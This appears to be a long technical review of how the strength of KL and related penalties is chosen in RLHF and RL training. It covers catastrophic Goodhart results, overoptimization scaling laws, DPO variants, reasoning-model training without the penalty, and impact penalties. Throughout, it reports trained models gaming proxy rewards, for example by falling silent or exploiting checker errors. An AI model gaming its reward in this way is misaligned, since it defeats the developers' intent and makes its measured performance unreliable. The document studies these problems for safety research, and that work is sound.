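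The proof multiplies the probability of every outcome above some high threshold by the same factor. Suppose an error above 10,000 has a base probability of 10⁻⁸. Raising that probability to 0.001 adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is about 0.0105 nats, which is 0.001 × log(100,000) minus a small correction because all other outcomes become slightly less likely.

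A developer could cancel this gain by setting β to 1,000, since the penalty would then be 10.5. But if the error distribution has a heavy tail, the system can use larger and rarer errors instead. In the table, the base probability of an error above t is 1/t², and the errors in every row add at least about 10 to the average proxy reward.

| Errors above | Base probability | Raised to | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty at β = 1,000 |
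|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.0105 | 10.5 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 0.15 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

For any β, some row further down the table makes the penalty negligible, so no β is strong enough. In the formula for the best policy, Z is infinite, so π* doesn't exist. If an error above t instead had probability e^(−t), gaining 10 points from errors above 10,000 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and using rarer errors would not reduce it.

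Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, though the policies in the theorem aren't necessarily disastrous. They behave almost like the base policy but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. If true value is light-tailed, its average stays close to the base policy's, so training has achieved nothing. This is less reassuring if the rare outputs can do harm as large as their scores.

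A language model with a limited output length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues reply that what matters is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the rewards well over the range they cover. For example, suppose a single exploit scores 10,000 and has a base probability of 10⁻⁸, while all other answers score within a few points of one another. At β = 500, the exploit makes up about 83% of the system's outputs. At β = 1,000, its share falls to about 0.02%, but a genuine one-point improvement raises an answer's odds by only 0.1%, so in this example a β large enough to control the exploit leaves almost no useful training.

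### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result, which assumes that the proxy reward is true value plus an independent error, that both are light-tailed, and that true value has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the average true value of the best policy rises without limit as β falls toward zero.

Suppose the proxy reward R is the sum of true value and error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Multiplying the policy's probabilities by exp(R/β) and renormalizing raises the average of each by 1/β. Average true value therefore rises by 1 at β = 1 and by 10 at β = 0.1, with KL divergences of 1 and 100 nats. If the error had a standard deviation of 10, average true value would rise by the same amount at each β, though the KL divergence at β = 1 would be 50.5 nats. In this example, even a very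 noisy proxy is worth optimizing, and weakening the penalty by lowering β always increases average true value.

The result depends on a best policy existing for every small β, which requires somewhat thinner tails than the paper's definition of "light" does. With exactly exponential tails, as in the e^(−t) example, Z is infinite once β is 1 or less, so no best policy exists.

Independence is the more doubtful condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example showing that it is not enough for the proxy to be right on average at every level of true value. True value is again normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for answers with a true value below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for the answers in between. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from answers in this middle range with large positive errors. However hard the system optimizes,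 the average true value never rises above about 1, even though the base policy sometimes produces much better answers and the proxy scores those accurately.

So the same β can be harmless or useless, depending on the shape of the error distribution and how the errors relate to true value. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar split without KL divergence, for random choice among actions above a rising score threshold. This resembles the earlier case of a quantilizer with a shrinking q. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies the strength of the effect in the more general case.

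### What open reward models look like

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

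Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its probability under the Llama model was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, so a KL penalty would deter this exploit.

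These measurements are encouraging but limited. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The experiment also measured rewards instead of errors, though heavy-tailed errors would not usually produce light-tailed rewards.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, overoptimization shouldn't happen, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, because text that causes large errors in a reward model may also have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

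They also qualify the theorem for heavy tails, which proves that bad policies exist but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which might still raise true value. A developer can also rule out the problem by using a bounded reward, but this creates a new error if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

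### Holding KL divergence at a target

Some developers adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target. This prevents unlimited drift, but Kwa and colleagues argue that it doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. If true value is light-tailed, a fixed KL divergence limits how much it can improve but doesn't limit the proxy reward.

Kwa and colleagues describe a system that can adjust three things: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how large the errors are when it does. With KL divergence fixed, the system can raise its proxy reward by moving to larger errors. Larger errors are rarer under the base policy, so producing them adds to the divergence, and the system has to offset this by exploiting less often or giving up quality. Once exploits supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses much less of it than exploiting less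 often. Kwa and colleagues therefore think true value would probably end up close to the base policy's.

The earlier numbers illustrate the incentive to exploit errors in the proxy reward. If ordinary quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise its mean by about 0.14 points. The same divergence adds 10 points of proxy reward through errors above 10,000, and about 550 points through errors above a million. A controller that holds KL divergence exactly on target would respond to all three policies in the same way.

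### When the base policy is an imitation

So far, the base policy has been one the designer trusts. In RLHF, it is usually a language model trained to imitate text written by people, and it is the people whom the designer has some reason to trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person imitated.

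KL divergence treats its two distributions differently. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the person from the imitator small. This heavily penalizes the imitator for ruling out things the person does, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things the person would never do. Suppose a person never deletes a certain file, and the imitator deletes it once in 10,000 tries. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.0001 nats. A system that deletes the file 1% of the time has a divergence of only 0.036 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

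Cohen and colleagues prove that more data does very little to fix this for an idealized imitator. Their imitator gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, and more weight to simpler ones. For each hypothesis that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one on which the person behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then starts maximizing reward. No past data can distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A system can wait for the event and follow the second hypothesis from then on, with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats.

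As the imitator sees more human behavior, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, so the switch requires a larger divergence. But this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the largest safe KL budget hardly increases, however much data there is.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real model. A system based on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The proxy reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They first used a fixed KL penalty but had trouble tuning it, because either the system found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the system learned nothing. They then switched to hard limits of 10 and 20 nats of KL divergence for a whole conversation.

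With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and empty replies received a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral predicts more silence once a conversation already contains several silences. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, and therefore a smaller budget per token, the share of silent turns stayed the same or rose. A low KL divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a system is behaving normally.

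The experiment only partly supports the theory. The theorem covers behaviors that are simple because they maximize reward, and silence is simple for a different reason. The proof also relies on an idealized imitator that nobody can build.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that it asks for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, any policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the person.

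That guarantee also depends on a number set in advance, the cutoff that determines which hypotheses count as plausible. The proof requires the cutoff to be smaller than the acceptable chance of failure times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, but the designer doesn't know that weight. A very small cutoff is safer but makes the system ask for help more often. We also don't yet have a practical way to compute such an imitator.

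### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the base policy but measure distance from it with chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. For the policy that raised the probability of an error from 10⁻⁸ to 0.001, the KL divergence is 0.0105, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

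Their theorem follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. Measure proxy reward and true value in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be the correlation between them. The proxy then equals r times true value plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with true value. A standard inequality limits how far the average of the remainder can move to √χ², the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the worst case, all of that movement inflates the proxy, so

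gain in true value ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) · √χ²] / r.

Maximizing the right-hand side gives the penalty weight quoted earlier, σ√(1 − r²). If the right-hand side is positive, the policy beats the base policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will make the right-hand side positive, so it can prevent harm without ensuring an improvement.

The method works very well in the three-action example. The spread of the proxy reward, σ, is about 0.30 and r is about 0.61, so the weight is 0.24. The best policy almost always takes the good action and takes the exploit 0.11% of the time, for a true value of about 1.89. With the KL penalty, the true value was at most about 1.12 for any β. The chi-squared penalty also helps when the estimate of r is fairly bad. A designer who believed r was 0.99 would still get about 1.27, compared with 1.10 for the base policy. But with any estimate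 above about 0.996, including the one from a sample that misses the exploit, the system takes the exploit every time and the true value is −100.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change how policies are compared when a system acts over many steps. RLHF compares the actions two policies take in the same situation, while the theorem compares how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. This matters because small differences in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy stayed close to it by RLHF's measure, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot giving a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

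In the diabetes simulator, the usual KL penalty scored −73.4, slightly below the base policy's −72.6. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions scored −47.6, and training with no penalty scored −599. The gap between the two penalties was much smaller in RLHF, where chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, against 16.37 for the base policy. The penalty scores are for the best of several penalty weights, chosen by true value. A designer who can't measure true value can't choose the weight that way, although the chi-squared penalty also did well over a wider range of weights.

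Rényi divergences are a family indexed by an order, and higher orders penalize large probability ratios more. KL divergence is the limit as the order approaches 1, and the divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that for any order above 1, a fixed cap on the divergence limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, provided the probability that the reward exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. Many heavy-tailed rewards meet this condition.

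That condition excludes power laws, such as the 1/t² tail in the table. If the probability of exceeding t falls like 1/t^1.5, the system can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no chi-squared divergence, just as it could with KL. Chi-squared divergence works for a wider range of errors, but the designer still has to know that the errors fall within that range.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward that they made heavy-tailed by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. This exaggerates extreme scores without changing which answer ranks higher. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under penalties that used divergences of order 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. The same pattern appeared when a model learned to exploit a reward model with strings of nonsensical tokens, which made the rewards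 heavy-tailed without any artificial change. The higher orders may have done better partly because their penalties were larger, since the penalty strength was 1 in every run and the divergence between two given policies never decreases as the order rises.

### A smaller region around the wrong target

Another objection applies to every penalty on distance. Wang and colleagues argue that maximizing a wrong proxy within a smaller region is still maximizing the wrong thing. They call KL regularization "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a wrong proxy without correcting it.

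The problem occurs even with rewards from automatic checkers, which are bounded, so heavy tails can't be the cause. Suppose a checker gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. The base model writes correct, accepted answers 10% of the time and wrong answers that the checker accepts 5% of the time. The formula for the best policy multiplies both probabilities by exp(1/β) before normalizing, so their ratio stays two to one at every β. At β = 0.2, correct answers rise to 64% and wrong but accepted ones to 32%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states the general point that the penalty "bounds how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change".

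Distance from the base policy is also a rough guide to where a reward model can be trusted. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted responses by whether the reward model's training data supported every token in its context. The reward model agreed with a stronger one on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. A KL penalty does not depend on whether a response is supported, and Dai and colleagues give this as a reason its strength is hard to set. A weak penalty lets the system produce unsupported responses, while a strong one keeps it from good responses that the reward model could have judged reliably.

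Wang and colleagues change the reward instead. For each prompt, they consider every set of true rewards within a total distance δ of the proxy's scores. They measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each set, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. When δ is small, this policy picks the top-scoring response, and as δ grows, it spreads its probability over responses with similar scores. In their experiments, a practical version reached a peak improvement of 1.43 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.27 for the best standard method. None of the runs used an explicit KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that the method beats a KL penalty with a well-chosen β.

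The methods also differ at their most cautious settings: as β grows, a KL-penalized system returns to the base policy, whereas as δ grows, the ideal policy for this method approaches a uniform choice among all possible responses, nearly all of which are gibberish. So a developer who is unsure of δ can't safely guess high. Wang and colleagues got their starting value for δ by comparing the proxy's scores with those of a stronger reward model on a small set of prompts, and used the stronger model again to tune the remaining settings. A developer whose best reward model is already the proxy would need people to judge the responses instead.

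## How the strength of the KL penalty is chosen in practice

Most developers have chosen β by trying a few values and keeping the one that did best on some measure. Developers have rarely calculated it from an estimate of how wrong the proxy might be. Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

### Adjusting β toward a target

OpenAI ran one of the first projects to train a language model on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on people's choices of the best of four outputs, then used it as the proxy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

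The penalty discouraged texts unlike those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores might be wrong. People judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also served to keep the writing coherent. A model trained without it produced repetitive gibberish.

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. Each update has three steps:

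1. Subtract the target from the current KL divergence and divide the result by the target.
2. If this relative error is above 0.2 or below −0.2, replace it with 0.2 or −0.2.
3. Multiply β by 1 plus a tenth of the error.

With a target of 10 nats, a model at 11 nats has an error of 0.1, so β rises by 1%. A model at 30 nats has an error of 2, which the controller caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. No update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 updates.

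Researchers still have to choose the target. The controller made experiments comparable, but it couldn't correct a target that was too loose. Ziegler and colleagues chose 6 nats for descriptive writing, 10 for cheerful writing and 8 for a test with a simulated rater. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained model than under the original. For summaries, they used a fixed β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

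An accident during the project showed that the penalty does little to stop a model from being trained toward the wrong goal. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both flipped, the model kept writing natural language while it was trained toward the lowest possible ratings. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

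### Sweeping β against human ratings

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained models with a range of fixed values of β and had people rate the answers from 1 to 7. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. They used 0.02 for all their models, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

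Human ratings are much closer to true value than the proxy reward is, so a sweep like this can reveal overoptimization that doesn't show up in the training score. But an average rating mostly reflects ordinary answers. If a model gave one terrible answer in every 10,000, rated 1 where a good answer would get 7, the average would fall by only 0.0006 points.

Raters can also make consistent errors. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters who wanted to work fast were mainly checking for copying, because it is an easy way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Choosing β by ratings like these would favor whichever value produced the most copying.

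Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β to prevent reinforcement learning from lowering their models' scores on several standard language benchmarks. The penalty in these runs measured divergence from the original GPT-3, but even β = 2, a hundred times their usual value, didn't bring the scores back, and it caused a large drop in reward. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning worked much better.

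When β is 0.02, the formula for the best policy multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, for each extra point of reward. That penalty would barely restrain a fully trained model from exploiting a one-point error in the reward. In practice, training stops well short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence on one task. After two million training samples, their models were still significantly below it, and further training closed most of the gap. A sweep therefore finds the best β for a particular amount of training, and a developer who trains for longer can't assume that it still works.

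The effect of a given KL coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a β of 0.02 in one project may be a stronger penalty than 0.1 in another. Borrowing a value from another paper is therefore risky.

Some developers also discard finished runs in which the model has drifted too far from the original. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to combine styles, such as negative and informal, with classifiers providing the reward. They used an adaptive controller, tried starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats. In their experience, runs with larger divergences tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

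That rule of thumb is sensible for fluent writing but unlikely to work for other purposes. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the teacher model learned to say nothing while staying within a KL budget of 20 nats, so it might well have passed the same filter.

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, object that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time, required developers to calibrate several settings together, including the coefficients of the KL controller. Their alternative has one main setting for KL control, and they report that its performance is less prone to sudden drops during training. They judged it by a reward model's scores and GPT-4's preferences, so they too were tuning for quality and did not test separately for rare harm.

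### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Collecting human ratings for every value of β is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoids this expense by treating the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value of an answer. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the OpenAI researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting point.

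Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score's gain over the base policy closely followed two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. A larger a means faster improvement at the start, and a larger b means earlier and more severe overoptimization. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

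The curves show how much gain is lost with a badly chosen KL budget. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the gain returns to zero at 4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Suppose a developer believes that a/b is 3 and trains to the corresponding peak, at 55 nats. If a/b is actually 2.5, the peak is at 20 nats, but the model still has about 82% of the largest possible gain. A moderate mistake therefore lowers average quality only somewhat, even though the location of the peak is very sensitive to a and b.

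Larger proxies led to less overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that developers might be able to reuse a KL budget for a somewhat larger model, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

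Developers can't reuse a KL setting chosen for one training method with a different one. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n did, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. The paper concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimize. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was much more similar across the two methods.

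Their most surprising result was that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty coefficient β, so every run followed the same curve. A larger β made the model settle at an earlier point on that curve, much as stopping the training early would have done. At any given KL divergence, the penalized models had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score. They therefore set β to zero in all their other experiments, but warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

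InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0 don't necessarily contradict this. Ouyang and colleagues trained every model for the same 256,000 episodes, so the one without a penalty may have been trained past its peak, and stopping it sooner might have worked as well as adding the penalty. But early stopping still requires the developer to choose a number, the stopping time instead of β, and the right choice also depends on the proxy's errors.

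A developer can also retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons as the model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, the study's formula implies that splitting training into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, multiplies the largest possible gain by k and the KL divergence at the peak by k². The researchers didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when there are many short rounds. If it holds even for two or three rounds, fresh data would help far more than a better β.

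The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is also a reward model. It may share errors with the proxies, and it can't reveal a mismatch between people's ratings and what they want. The researchers thought that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that were.

### What later experiments found

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. β appears in the formula that the training minimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in DPO too. When GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer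 answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The original study had found no clear rule for the effect of data. In the new results, the gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

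For 300,000 comparisons, their rule suggests a budget of about 12.6 nats if every possible answer is relevant to every prompt, and about 8 nats if 1% are. A hundredfold error in the guess about relevance therefore changes the budget by less than 5 nats, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to calculate a budget instead of searching for one. But the experiments covered best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights the base policy's answers, so the rule may not give the right budget for reinforcement learning, which uses much more KL divergence.

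*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also supports the finding that the penalty adds little. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to get high scores from a judge built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. When a much stronger judge evaluated the results, reward hacking was similar at every setting. A β above 0.1 might have prevented the hacking, perhaps by preventing most of the learning as well, but the experiment didn't test higher values.

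### A different β for each example

A single β can't account for differences in reliability between examples, so several versions of DPO relax the penalty during training. β-DPO adjusts β for each batch, based on how clearly the model separates preferred answers from rejected ones. TR-DPO periodically replaces the base policy with the current model, so limits on divergence can multiply with each replacement, as they do in repeated best-of-n training.

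Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and choose a β for each pair of answers. Their method, ε-DPO, computes how much more likely the model is to write the preferred answer than the rejected one, and estimates how this ratio would change if β were slightly smaller or larger. To avoid the compute needed to train extra models, it shifts the current model's scores for each possible next token slightly away from the base policy's scores to imitate a smaller β, or slightly towards them to imitate a larger one.

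If the ratio rises steadily as β falls, the method uses β/(1 + ε) for that pair, where ε is a small number the developer picks. If the ratio rises steadily as β grows, it uses β/(1 − ε). Otherwise, β stays the same. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update. For example, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each pair gets a β of 0.099, 0.1 or 0.101.

If the rule lowered β for every pair, these small changes would halve it in about 70 updates, and the published algorithm sets no minimum. The rule also relies entirely on the preference data. It lowers β when doing so would help the model tell preferred answers from rejected ones, which is useful if the labels are right. But if raters consistently preferred a harmful kind of answer, the rule could weaken the penalty where the developer needed it.

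Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO, which adapts β to improve scores, beats β-DPO, TR-DPO and most other versions of DPO. They tested it on general chatbot benchmarks and a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even on the dialogue dataset, they measured how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answer to the one in the dataset. These tests can't show whether the method also prevents rare serious failures.

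### Dropping the penalty for checkable rewards

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers often train them on problems with known answers, so that a simple rule can provide the reward and there is no learned reward model to exploit.

*DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives a complete recipe for training a model to reason at length. It starts from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same question, and removes the KL penalty. The stated reason is that a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to reason this way, and "thus this restriction is not necessary".

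This shows that the penalty gets in the way, but not that it's safe to remove. The better argument for removing it is that *DAPO* reduces the errors in the proxy reward directly, instead of limiting how far the model can exploit them. It gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, on the grounds that learned reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. The researchers also rewrote problems so that every answer is a whole number, which the checker is less likely to misread. For instance, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c would now ask for a + b + c.

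The resulting model scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. DeepSeek's comparable model, built on the same base, had scored 47 after twice as many training steps. *DAPO* divides its improvement over ordinary GRPO among five changes, but removing the penalty isn't one of them, so the results don't show what removing it contributed. They also cover only mathematics.

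*DAPO* still limits how fast the model changes. Within one round of training, raising a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its starting value does not improve the training objective. But the starting value is reset each round, so a token that begins with a probability of 1% could become nearly certain after 19 rounds. The limit therefore keeps training stable but does not keep the model close to the base policy.

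*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with ordinary PPO. Rule-based rewards and no KL penalty were enough to increase both the length of the model's reasoning and its benchmark scores. It beat DeepSeek's model, trained from the same base model, on three mathematics and science benchmarks in a tenth of the training steps. *UloRL* (2025) and *AdaThinking-E* (2026) followed *DAPO* in removing the penalty, the latter citing better exploration during training. In each case, the developers set β to zero because doing so helped the model learn or because they saw no need for the penalty, not for safety reasons.

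Some larger projects also omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers originally introduced it to prevent reward hacking, and cites the technical reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, as recent work that leaves it out. Less is public about some of the best-known reasoning models. *DAPO* (2025) says that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key training details in their accounts of their reasoning models.

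Wang and colleagues train without a KL penalty, but they still measure how far the model has drifted in KL divergence and use that to adjust how much error they allow for in the reward.

*Gradient Regularization* proposes a different penalty, on how sharply the proxy reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters, because a reward that stays high under such changes is thought more likely to be accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the theory behind this needs several extra assumptions, including continuous actions, which a model that writes text doesn't have. It also notes that a reward could be stable without being accurate, for example when the checker reliably accepts a wrong answer. The developer still has to choose a weight for the new penalty.

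How much protection developers lose by dropping the KL penalty depends on what training would do without it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied models trained with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training alone reduced the share of wrong answers among those the checker accepted. Raising β to 0.3 canceled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the model back toward the base policy's mix of right and wrong answers. In other settings, the wrong answers came to dominate. With one training method, their share ranged from 5% to 100% depending on the conditions, and accuracy fell from 93% to zero as that share rose.

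By the same reasoning, a penalty should have helped in those cases. *Wrong the Same Way* concludes that "KL is not a free defense" and that it helps only if the base policy's mix is better than the one training would reach. A developer who has to choose β before training usually doesn't know which mix is better.

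## The weight on an impact penalty

A KL penalty is only as good as the base policy it keeps the system close to. Impact penalties do without a base policy. They compare the world after the system acts with a baseline, such as the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing. The system then maximizes

task reward − λ · (change from the baseline).

With an impact penalty, designers hope to leave most of what they care about out of the task reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give two examples that limit the penalty weight λ from below and above. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase instead of breaking it, so λ has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the few seconds saved. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so λ must also be small enough that the penalty doesn't outweigh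 the reward for the whole task.

### What the penalty guarantees

Suppose the task reward can't exceed M, and doing nothing has zero reward and zero impact. A system that picks the best plan never picks one with a negative total, so the impact of its plan is at most M/λ. If every disaster has an impact of at least C, any λ above M/C rules out all of them.

The designers write the task reward, so they can know M, but they don't know C, the impact of the mildest disaster under this particular measure. They also need the system to act, and a useful plan with reward r and impact I beats doing nothing only if λ is below r/I. This argument therefore yields a λ that is both safe and useful only if M/C is less than r/I.

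*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) recommends a bounded task reward so that the system can't trade a huge impact for a huge gain. It also suggests several ways to measure impact. In one, designers describe the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the most that switching on the AI changes the probability of any combination of these facts. Other researchers have since tested simpler measures in simulation.

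### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind measure impact by which states the system can no longer reach. In a deterministic environment, the reachability of one state from another is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps between them and γ is a discount factor of 1 or slightly less. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. An unreachable state has a reachability of 0.

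Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all possible states, compared with the baseline. States that become easier to reach count as zero. A simpler measure depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline, but it gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

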